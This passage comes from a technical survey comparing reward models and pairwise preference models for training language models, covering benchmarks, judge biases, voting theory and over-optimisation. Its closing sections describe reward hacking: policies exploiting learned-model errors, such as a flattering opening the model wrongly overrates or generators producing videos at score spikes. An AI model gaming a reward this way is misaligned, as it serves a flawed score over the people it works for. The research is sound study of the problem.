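| Gemma-2B | Preference model | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Reward model | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Preference model | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The preference model's main advantage is in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. With LLaMA3-8B, its error rate there was 5.2%, compared with 12.2% for the reward model. In every other category, the two models' error rates differed by less than 2 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that the preference model can check two solutions to the same problem against each other and, if their answers differ, look for the step where they diverge.

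The experiment may understate the preference model's accuracy. Ye and colleagues spent more than 2,000 GPU-hours tuning the data and settings, mainly for the reward model, then reused most of them for the preference model. The training data also contained little mathematics or code, so they suggest that the preference model generalises better to unfamiliar tasks.

However, *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that in RewardBench's reasoning category, correct mathematical answers appear in a box, while incorrect ones follow a heading. A model of either kind could use this difference to pick the correct answer without checking the mathematics. By 2025 the best models also scored above 95% on the benchmark, which made it hard to tell them apart by score.

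Whitehouse and colleagues made a newer matched comparison, using judges that reason before they decide. They used the same 22,000 synthetic pairs to train a pairwise judge, which reads both responses, and a pointwise judge, which scores one response at a time. They gave the pointwise judge no correct scores to learn from, but rewarded it whenever its two separate scores put the pair in the right order.

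Their main measure counts a pair as correct only if the pairwise judge chooses the better response in both orders, or if the pointwise judge gives it a higher score. The table shows this measure for the 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. The last column uses a more lenient measure that averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and counts each of the pointwise judge's ties as half correct.

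| Judge | Strict accuracy | Changed verdicts or ties | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Pairwise, 8B, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70B | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

The pointwise judge is clearly better on the strict measure, but the two methods differ by less than a percentage point at each size on the lenient one. The pointwise judge's lead therefore comes almost entirely from how the test scores inconsistent verdicts. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge has higher lenient accuracy at 8 billion parameters (61.7% to 57.3%) and the pairwise judge has higher lenient accuracy at 70 billion (70.8% to 68.3%), but 350 pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions from either gap.

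Studies also use different scoring rules, and an accuracy figure for a pairwise judge means little without knowing them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs its pairwise judge with the responses in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts conflict. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, it counts a win only if the correct response beats every incorrect one.

Other tests favour comparison but are narrower. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compares the two methods for judging images of vehicles in generated driving scenes. Both versions used the same frozen image model, and the pairwise version chose correctly 95% of the time and the pointwise version 91%. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests judges of generated video. The best pairwise judge agreed with people on 74% of pairs, excluding ties, and beat every pointwise judge. The paper still recommends pointwise scores for training reward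 models, because they are better calibrated, and pairwise judgements for choosing between close candidates.

Reasoning also affects accuracy, which complicates comparisons between older reward models and newer judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that its best critique-writing models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle errors, and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Its best Bradley-Terry models scored 82.4% and 73.7%. The two groups started from different language models, and the paper credits the gain to writing a critique before giving a score, so the result is weak evidence on whether comparing responses improves accuracy.

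A judge that writes out its verdict can also fail to give one in the required format. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two versions of a pairwise judge called Rubric-RM gave a readable verdict on 40–73% of pairs. Accuracy on those pairs was 51–67%, but counting unreadable verdicts as errors lowered it to 21–49%. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the probability that the judge assigns to the letter "A".

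### Superficial differences between responses

When two answers are equally good, their most noticeable difference may be length or tone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tests how strongly such features affect a judge. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. Pairwise judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When the same language models scored each answer separately, the preference switched 9% of the time. The gap was similar for models with 3 billion and about 70 billion parameters.

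One possible explanation is that the scores were too coarse to register small changes. When two responses followed all their formatting instructions equally well, separate scores were identical 85–93% of the time, while pairwise judges called a tie in only 2–7% of cases. But separate scoring also did better when the responses differed in quality. After the researchers made an instruction-breaking response sound more assertive, pairwise judges often preferred it to one that followed the instructions, while separate scoring still reliably identified the better response.

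These judges were general language models given a prompt. They had not been trained specifically as preference models, and they did not reason before answering. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about using AI judges to label data than about preference models fitted to people's choices.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found in *The Comparative Trap* that pairwise judging strengthened biases towards long and authoritative answers. To reduce this, they had the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. This improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and outperformed pointwise judging on MT-Bench, a more ordinary set of questions. The problem may therefore be that the judge compares the responses before assessing either on its own.

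Scoring one response at a time also has weaknesses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that pairwise judgements agree better with people, while pointwise judges are more vulnerable to responses written to fool them. Trained reward models also have length bias. One of the Bradley-Terry models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* chose a correct response over an incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the incorrect one was longer. For a model trained on a different, multilingual part of the dataset, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The choice of training data can therefore greatly affect how much length influences a score.

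### The number of comparisons

Many training methods sample several responses to each prompt and reward the better ones. With 16 responses, a reward model computes 16 scores, whereas a preference model needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 in both orders. Even comparing each pair once means processing each response 15 times. The difference is modest for smaller groups, since four responses need four scores or six comparisons.

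Models that reason before judging use even more computation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that a critique-writing model uses more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as a conventional reward model, which needs only the equivalent of one generated token. At 100 times the computation per judgement, 120 comparisons would use 750 times as much as 16 scores. The paper describes critique-writing models as impractical for training with tight limits on computation or response time, but useful for small evaluations.

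Developers can reduce the number of comparisons in several ways:

| Method for 16 responses | Comparisons | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | Cost grows with the square of the group size |
| Sorting | At most 49 | Relies on transitive preferences |
| Ring | 16 | Each response meets only two others |
| Fixed opponent | 16 | Measures results against one response only |
| Knockout tournament | 15 | Finds a winner but not a full ranking |

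*Nemotron 3 Nano* uses the ring. The judge compares each response with the next one in the list, and the last with the first, so every response appears once in each position. A response's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If the judge gives both responses in a pair the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 2, which favours the first response, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. With 128 prompts in a training batch, the ring takes 2,048 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 15,360. The drawback is that a response's reward may depend on which responses are next to it in the list.

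NVIDIA's later reports make different choices about which responses to compare. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair to obtain a better training signal, despite the extra computation. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers compared each response with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, a Google model. Using the same answer for every response makes the results easier to compare. But each response then gets a single number, so this signal cannot represent a cycle of preferences among them.

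Knockout tournaments suit best-of-$n$ selection. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PairJudge RM, which runs a knockout tournament between candidate solutions to mathematics problems, with large reported gains over reward models, especially on harder problems. The survey also notes that scores have an advantage in searches that build a solution step by step, because a program can store and reuse the score of a partial solution, whereas a comparison applies only to the two candidates involved.

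A developer can also use both kinds of model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project on conversational language models, trained a reward model and a preference model from Llama 3.1 70B on the same data. The reward model's scores guide training, and both models supply win rates for evaluation.

### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model, the intermediate design from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can represent cycles with little more computation than a reward model. The language model processes each response only once to produce a list of numbers called an embedding. Comparing every pair among 16 responses therefore takes 16 passes through the language model and 120 very small calculations.

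In the smallest version, each embedding has two numbers, $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$, which mark a point on a plane. The log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ are

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

The formula is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign, so the model needs no second pass to correct for position.

The researchers fix the length of every embedding at 1, so each response in this version is a point on a circle. If $\theta_i$ is the angle of response $i$, the formula becomes

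$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

A response therefore beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, each response is 120 degrees behind the next, with A coming after C. Each scores $\sin 120^\circ \approx 0.87$ against the next, and $\sigma(0.87)$ is about 70%, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time.

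The full model adds up the results from several planes, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. In the example, a weight of 3 would raise each win rate from 70% to 93%. With enough planes, the formula can reproduce any set of log-odds among a finite number of responses. Bradley-Terry is the special case where the embedding is $(r_i, 1)$ and its length is not fixed, which reduces the formula to $r_i - r_j$.

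*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* builds artificial cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings. On these cycles, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, and the Bradley-Terry model 50–63%. This confirms that the General Preference Model's design works as intended, but the Bradley-Terry model could not have matched its result, because giving each response a single score can never reproduce all three choices in a cycle.

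The results on ordinary preferences are less consistent. On RewardBench, the best version of the General Preference Model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. In Huang and colleagues' later tests on RewardBench 2, the advantage almost disappeared. With the smaller language model, Bradley-Terry scored 55.9% and the two versions of the General Preference Model scored 55.3% and 56.4%. With the larger one, Bradley-Terry scored 70.1% and the two versions scored 70.1% and 69.7%.

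Higher accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee a better policy either. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also uses both models to train policies by self-play, with two algorithms and two model sizes. After three rounds, the policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. They also wrote longer answers, and their length-corrected win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same embeddings but keeps the planes separate during training.

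### Separating the score from the cycle

Huang and colleagues identify a limit on what the General Preference Model can represent. Suppose A, B and C still form a cycle, and a fourth response, D, beats all three. A single circle cannot represent this, because D beats only responses less than half a turn ahead of it, and three responses that form a cycle never fit inside half a circle. More planes make some such cases possible, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response.

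This matters because a response that beats all the others is the one that an unpenalised Nash policy should always give. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the embeddings:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{v_i^\top W v_j}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

Here $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix, which compares embeddings as before. If the cyclic part never exceeds 1 and D's score is 2 points above those of A, B and C, D's log-odds against each of them are at least 1. D therefore beats each of them at least 73% of the time, regardless of how they compare with one another.

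They tested this hybrid and a General Preference Model with two planes on artificial data in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. Half of the six pairs involve the dominant response. Both models learned those pairs first, which raised accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid learned the dominant response faster and ended with higher accuracy than the two-plane model. A version with one plane failed to learn the cycle.

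On RewardBench 2, the best hybrid scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B and 71.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, beating Bradley-Terry by 1.7 and 0.9 percentage points. Such small gains are hard to interpret. With Llama-3.1-8B, removing the limit on embedding length, which is supposed to help, raised accuracy by 0.6 points with two planes but lowered it by 1.0 with one. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally valid answers, 74.5% against 73.5%, but those percentages match 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102, a difference of one question.

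The formula also does not always separate transitive and cyclic preferences cleanly. The second part is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero. If their average is $m$, response $i$ has an average cyclic score of $v_i^\top W m$ against the others. This gives each response a single number, which acts as another transitive score. In one trained model, the average embedding was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, well away from zero, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some transitive signal. A developer therefore cannot use the size of that part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

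## Whose preferences the trained model serves

People disagree about which response is better, but one trained model usually has to serve them all. The training method therefore acts as a voting rule. The possible responses are the candidates, the people who supply comparisons are the voters, and the trained policy is the result. Several findings from voting theory apply directly.

### Four ideas from voting theory

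The earlier example with five voters shows how the main rules differ. Two voters rank $y_1$ first, then $y_2$, then $y_3$. The other three rank $y_3$ first, then $y_1$, then $y_2$.

| Response | Average win rate against the others | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 70% | 1 |
| $y_2$ | 20% | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 60% | 2 |

The Borda count ranks candidates by their average win rate, so it picks $y_1$. The Copeland rule counts how many opponents a candidate beats, whatever the margin, and picks $y_3$. Here $y_3$ beats every other candidate, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Copeland always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, but Borda may not. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the candidates that no other distribution beats on average. For these voters, it gives $y_3$ every time.

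### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a model that can give each response any score. Fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data, and this ranking is the Borda count when every pair is equally common.

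Swamy and colleagues instead describe reward-based methods as "akin to computing Copeland Winners", but Borda is the accurate description. They define a Copeland winner in words as the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up winning margins, which gives the Borda order. The definition and the formula agree in their own example, where every preference is either unanimous or evenly split, but disagree for the five voters. There, the margins of $y_1$ add up to $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and those of $y_3$ to $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, so $y_1$ wins under the formula although $y_3$ beats more opponents.

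The Borda count can reward dishonest voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may misreport their preferences to influence the reward model. The three voters who want $y_3$ could get it by falsely ranking $y_1$ last, which would cut its average win rate from 70% to 40%. A maximal lottery selects $y_3$ even if they vote honestly, but it can reward dishonesty in other cases. If three voters' rankings of A, B and C form a cycle, the lottery gives each option an equal chance. The voter who ranks them A, B, C could make B the Condorcet winner by putting it first, and would gain if they like B nearly as much as A.

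*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against standard conditions from voting theory. It assumes that each voter's ranking comes from a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the learned reward must have the same form. Bradley-Terry fitting, and a broad family of similar methods, can then rank response A below response B even though every voter prefers A. This happens because one set of weights has to fit every response. It cannot happen when each response's score is fitted separately and pairs are sampled evenly, because A would also have the higher average win rate. The paper proposes a method based on Copeland's voting rule that avoids the failure.

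### The Nash policy as a maximal lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Nash policy without a KL penalty is a maximal lottery. Voting theorists define this lottery by margins, the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$. Dividing a margin by the number of voters gives $2\mathcal{P}(a \succ b) - 1$, so a distribution whose expected margin is never negative wins at least half the time. The proof counts an indifferent voter as half a vote for each side. Ordinary comparison data does this automatically if indifferent people choose at random.

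The Nash policy therefore always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. Liu and colleagues extended this result to populations without a Condorcet winner, using the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If three responses form a cycle and all beat a fourth, the Smith set consists of those three. When no pair is tied, the Nash policy never gives a response outside the set.

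Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs preserve this property. If the payoff varies continuously around an even split, a loss must have a lower payoff than a tie, and a win must raise the payoff above that of a tie by exactly as much as the matching loss lowers it. A learned preference model meets the second condition only if its probabilities for the two orders of a pair of responses sum to 100%. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use, including those of Munos and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, do not guarantee this. Policies trained with these models could therefore include responses from outside the Smith set.

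Maximal lotteries also resist duplicates, which matters because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose 30% of people rank $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ and 70% rank $y_3$, $y_1$, $y_2$. The average win rate is 70% for $y_3$ and 65% for $y_1$, so Borda picks $y_3$. If a reworded copy of $y_2$ is added, the average for $y_1$ rises to 77%, because everyone prefers it to both versions, and Borda switches to $y_1$. A maximal lottery picks $y_3$ in both cases.

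The copy changes the reward model's ranking only because it adds comparisons with $y_2$. If the original and the copy together appeared as often as the original had alone, the ranking would stay the same. A developer who samples responses from a policy may therefore avoid much of the problem, since rewording an answer does not by itself make the policy give that answer more often.

Removing a response that has zero probability in a maximal lottery leaves the lottery maximal, but removing one with positive probability can change the result completely. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Without C, it always gives A.

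Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these properties on Gemma 2 2B with one prompt asking for a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of several invented populations, then trained one copy of the model using a reward model and another using Swamy and colleagues' SPO. For a population that matched the five voters, the reward-trained model almost always gave the Borda winner, and the SPO-trained model almost always gave the Condorcet winner. Without the colour standing in for $y_2$, both gave the majority's choice. When the preferences were cyclic, the SPO-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model settled on one. The experiment confirms the theory for one-word answers from three options, but it does not test whether ordinary prompts divide people in these ways.

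### A population split 51 to 49

Munos and colleagues used a three-type population with cyclic preferences to argue that the Nash policy better reflects diversity. The result is different when people disagree over only two answers. Suppose 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy without a penalty always gives A, as does maximising a fitted reward.

Swamy and colleagues argue for randomising, using an example in which each of two options suits half the population. They argue that small errors in a reward model will tip the policy towards one option and leave half the people unsatisfied. Without a penalty, the Nash policy has the same weakness. When the split is exactly 50%, every policy ties with every other, so always giving the same option is a Nash policy. A slight error in the preference model makes one option the only Nash policy.

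A KL penalty gives both methods some diversity. With an even reference policy, each method sets the log-odds of A over B to the gap between the two answers divided by the penalty weight. For a weight of 0.1:

| What training maximises | Gap between A and B | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability (Nash) | 0.01 | 52.5% A, 47.5% B |
| Win probability minus loss probability (Nash) | 0.02 | 55% A, 45% B |
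| Bradley-Terry score | 0.04 | 60% A, 40% B |

The Nash policy in the first row looks more balanced only because of the difference in scale described earlier. Near an even split, the logistic curve has a slope of one quarter, so the score gap of $\log(51/49) \approx 0.04$ corresponds to a difference of 0.01 in probability. A penalty weight of 0.1 on win probabilities therefore has the same effect as a weight of 0.4 on scores. Lowering the Nash weight to 0.025 would also produce a 60/40 split. On any one prompt with two answers, both methods can reach the same splits, so neither has an advantage in diversity.

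A developer might instead want the policy to mirror the population and give A 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this goal to Xiao and colleagues, who argued that a narrow majority is not a good reason to ignore everyone else. With an even reference policy and a weight of 1, the reward-based policy matches the population's split on any two-answer prompt, because its log-odds then equal the population's. No single weight does this for the Nash policy, which needs about 0.25 to match a 51/49 split and 0.18 to match 90/10.

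This agrees with Shi and colleagues' theorem that no game of this kind can match such a target in general, although their theorem covers games without a penalty. They also assume that each payoff depends smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities and not on the number of possible responses. They give a payoff that works if it may depend on that number, but nobody knows the number for a language model. The reward-based match also has a practical problem, because a real reference policy does not give every answer equally often. Xiao and colleagues achieve the match by slightly modifying the reward objective.

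### How much people benefit on average

A policy can follow the majority and still leave people worse off on average than another policy would. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how large this loss can be. In their model, each person gets a benefit $u$ between 0 and 1 from each response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y) - u(y')))$. The number $k$ sets how reliably people pick the response that benefits them more. With $k = 5$, someone who gets 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the first response 99% of the time.

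A method's distortion is the highest average benefit that any allowed policy could provide, divided by the average benefit of the method's policy, in the worst possible population. For the Nash policy, the distortion is at most

$$\frac{k}{4\,(\sigma(k) - \tfrac12)},$$

which is 2.5 for $k = 5$ and 5.0 for $k = 10$. The proof is short. Write $U$ for a policy's average benefit, $\pi_N$ for the Nash policy and $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest average benefit. The Nash policy at least ties with $\pi^*$, and the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, so

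$$0 \le \mathcal{P}(\pi_N \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \le \tfrac{k}{4}\,U(\pi_N) - \big(\sigma(k) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging gives the bound. For reward maximisation without a penalty, Gölz and colleagues apply a similar argument twice, so their upper bound is the square of this one, which is 6.4 for $k = 5$ and 25 for $k = 10$. The true figure may be lower, but they prove that it is always worse than the Nash policy's, and at least about twice as bad when $k$ is large.

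If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than the Nash policy when there are many responses. Suppose $k = 5$ and 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from response $a$ and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from $a$ and 0.1 from every other response. The minority's stronger preference offsets the majority's larger size, so every comparison comes out at about 50%. The data therefore can't show that $a$ is best, although its average benefit is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08.

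Limits on how far the policy may move from the reference policy can make reward-based training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which nearly all comparisons involve $c$, but the reference policy almost never gives $c$, so the trained policy can effectively give only $a$ or $b$. Most people get a utility of 1 from $c$, a little from $a$ and nothing from $b$. A tiny minority benefits only from $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$, but the minority's votes make $b$ win slightly more often than $a$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, and the trained policy gives $b$, which benefits almost nobody.

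In cases like this, the distortion of reward-based training grows exponentially with $k$, while the Nash policy keeps its original bound because it depends on the direct comparison of $a$ with $b$. However, the construction relies on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the two match.

Their analysis also treats each prompt separately and ignores how a network generalises between prompts. Distortion describes the worst case, so it does not predict which method will benefit people more on ordinary questions. A method can also do well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion by group.

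### Objections to majority rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving out this information spares most users a small inconvenience but may prevent the others from learning how to afford college. If the only options are to include or omit the information, Borda, Copeland and a maximal lottery all select omission, so replacing the reward model with a preference model would not help the minority.

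Accounting for how strongly people feel would help, but comparisons may not contain that information. Suppose half of a population gains 3 from response B compared with A and the other half loses 1. In a second population, half gains 1 and half loses 3. If people always choose what is better for them, both populations split evenly between A and B, although B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons. Gölz and colleagues can guarantee a share of the average benefit because they assume that people choose less consistently when less is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be harmful.

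Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend majority rule by arguing that a Condorcet winner is a consensus choice. There is some reason to doubt this in the five-voter example, where two voters rank the Condorcet winner, $y_3$, last and nobody ranks the Borda winner, $y_1$, last. If each step up the ranking is worth the same to everyone, $y_1$ also gives a greater average benefit, 1.4 steps compared with 1.2 for $y_3$.

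In other populations, Borda is the rule that reduces average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people value response $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response $b$ is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and everyone values $c$ at 2. The Condorcet winner is $a$, which also has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. But $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time, which gives it an average win rate of 65% against 60% for $a$, so a reward model ranks $b$ first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because the information matters far more to some people than to others.

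### Objections to random answers

Sometimes giving the minority's answer satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, always giving A satisfies 70% of them, while giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies only 58%. Swamy and colleagues value randomising because nobody then always gets the answer they like less. This matters most to someone who asks many such questions. Someone who asks once may get an answer that most people think is worse, and two people with the same question may get conflicting advice.

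The case for randomising is stronger when preferences form a cycle, because whichever response the model gives, a majority would prefer another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a mix of responses reflects this lack of agreement, whereas a reward-trained model picks one response arbitrarily. How much this matters depends on how often the leading responses form a cycle.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* questions whether the game's goal is too pessimistic for generative models, since a Nash policy prepares for the opponent that would do best against it. Gölz and colleagues' proof offers a reply. One possible opponent is the policy with the highest average benefit, so preparing for every opponent limits how far the Nash policy's average benefit can fall below that policy's.

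### Separate policies for different groups

If groups of people want different answers, a developer could train a separate policy for each group. In the 51/49 case, everyone would get the answer they prefer. But the developer has to know who belongs to which group, and each policy has less data to learn from. Gölz and colleagues consider it hopeless to sort people into groups when the data don't record who made each comparison and each person may have made only one.

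Populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise win rates. Suppose one population has a voter who ranks $b$, $a$, $c$ and another who ranks $c$, $a$, $b$, while a second population has the rankings $a$, $b$, $c$ and $c$, $b$, $a$. Both produce a 50% win rate for every pair, although the voters' favourites are $b$ and $c$ in the first population and $a$ and $c$ in the second. Some methods estimate the groups anyway. Shi and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, which models the population as a mixture so that training can account for minority opinion.

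Detecting disagreement is easier than finding out who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and a wide distribution suggests that people judge the response differently. They tested the model on Anthropic's comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling it which was which. Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores with these mixed labels, compared with 77–89% when all the labels were for helpfulness or all were for harmlessness.

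They then used the method on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This approach gives more influence to a minority that strongly objects to a response, and does not require a preference model.

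### Replacing the game with a Markov chain

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proposes a target that involves no opponent. It starts with a response $x$ from the reference policy and replaces it with a response $y$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(U(x,y)\big),$$

where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeating the replacement leads to a stable distribution over responses, which becomes the trained policy.

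When preferences are close to what a score can represent, the first replacement gives almost the same result as reward-based training. A response's reward is its average value of $U$ against responses from the reference policy. If $U$ measures winning margins, this is a Borda count weighted by how often the reference policy gives each response. The second replacement adds most of the effect of cyclic preferences, so a developer might stop after two. For the 51/49 population, if $U$ is the win probability minus one half, all divided by 0.1, the result is 52.5% and 47.5%, the same as the penalised Nash policy.

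However, the chain can neglect a Condorcet winner. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and 53% of people prefer a fourth response, D, to each of them. With an even reference policy, the two methods give D this often:

| Penalty weight | Nash policy | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.001% |

As the penalty shrinks, the Nash policy moves towards always giving D, while the chain almost never gives it. From A, the chain is most likely to move to C, which 67% of people prefer to A, and it rarely moves to D, which only 53% prefer to A. It therefore keeps cycling among the other three responses, even though most people prefer D to each of them.

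## What happens under heavy optimisation, and what developers use

All of these training targets assume that the learned model matches people's preferences. But training makes the policy produce whatever the model rates highly, including responses it rates highly by mistake. Umer and colleagues summarise experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true quality rose at first, then fell as the policy kept optimising the learned score. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. The peak depended on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the weight of the KL penalty.

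Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences may avoid the over-optimisation that occurs with reward models, but Ye and colleagues warn that a policy can over-optimise a learned preference model too. Switching from scores to win rates blocks some ways of exploiting a model, but not others.

### How a win rate changes the problem

A win rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much the policy gains from one badly misjudged response. Suppose that one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses uses a trick, such as a flattering opening, and that the learned model wrongly scores these responses 10 points above all the others, which it rates equally. With $\beta = 1$, the reward-based policy uses the trick 96% of the time. In the preference game, a weight of 0.25 has about the same effect on small differences, but the Nash policy then uses the trick only 0.7% of the time.

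This protection disappears when errors are small. If the model gives the trick a 60% chance of beating an ordinary response, both policies multiply its odds by about 1.5. A mild but consistent bias towards longer answers is an error of this kind. If the penalty shrinks towards zero, both policies end up using the trick every time, because the model gives it a better than even chance against every alternative.

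Large errors matter most when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not very rare. Umer and colleagues cite work by Kwa and colleagues showing that a KL penalty does not solve the problem in that case. Win rates are bounded, so they cannot have errors of this kind. A developer can also bound scores by passing them through a curve that flattens at both ends, so preventing heavy-tailed errors doesn't require a function of two responses.

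Self-play also changes the opponent as the policy improves. Munos and colleagues suspected that their best-response policy had exploited the preference model's errors about one fixed opponent. In self-play, such an exploit stops working once the opponent's responses change. But a trick that works against every opponent keeps its advantage. In the example above, responses with the trick have a win rate 50 percentage points higher than those without it, however often the opponent also uses it.

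### Limiting a reward model's scores

Some exploitable errors come from the way developers fit scores. When one kind of response always wins, the Bradley-Terry loss, like DPO's, keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. *SoliReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for video generation, reports that training only on pairs with a winner can produce spikes in the scores, and that a video generator then learns to make the videos that score at those spikes. It proposes adding pairs of good videos labelled as ties, which pulls the scores of good videos closer together.

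Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found a similar problem in a model that judges generated images by writing its own criteria and then giving a score from 0 to 10. When they rewarded the judge according to Bradley-Terry win probabilities, its scores moved towards the two ends of the scale. They replaced this with a reward that depends only on whether the better image's score exceeds the worse one's by a certain margin, so widening the gap further does not increase the reward. The resulting model learns from pairs but still scores each image separately.

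### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test would fit a reward model and a preference model to the same labels, starting from the same language model, and use each to train a copy of the same policy. Both policies would need fresh responses throughout, since Ye and colleagues' results suggest that fresh data alone can produce large gains. The two runs should also use equal compute, including the extra compute needed to compare pairs.

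A fairer comparison would use policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy, rather than runs with equal penalty weights, because win rates and scores have different scales. People, or a model that supplied none of the labels, should then judge several checkpoints from each run, because a single checkpoint cannot show whether quality has begun to fall.

A further control would convert the reward model's scores into win probabilities and average them over each group of responses. If this worked as well as a preference model, the preference model's benefit would come from limiting the reward rather than from evaluating two responses together.

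Few experiments come close to these conditions. The INPO experiment described earlier used the same algorithm with both kinds of model, and the preference model produced the better policy. But the experiment ran for only three rounds, so it is weak evidence about heavy optimisation.

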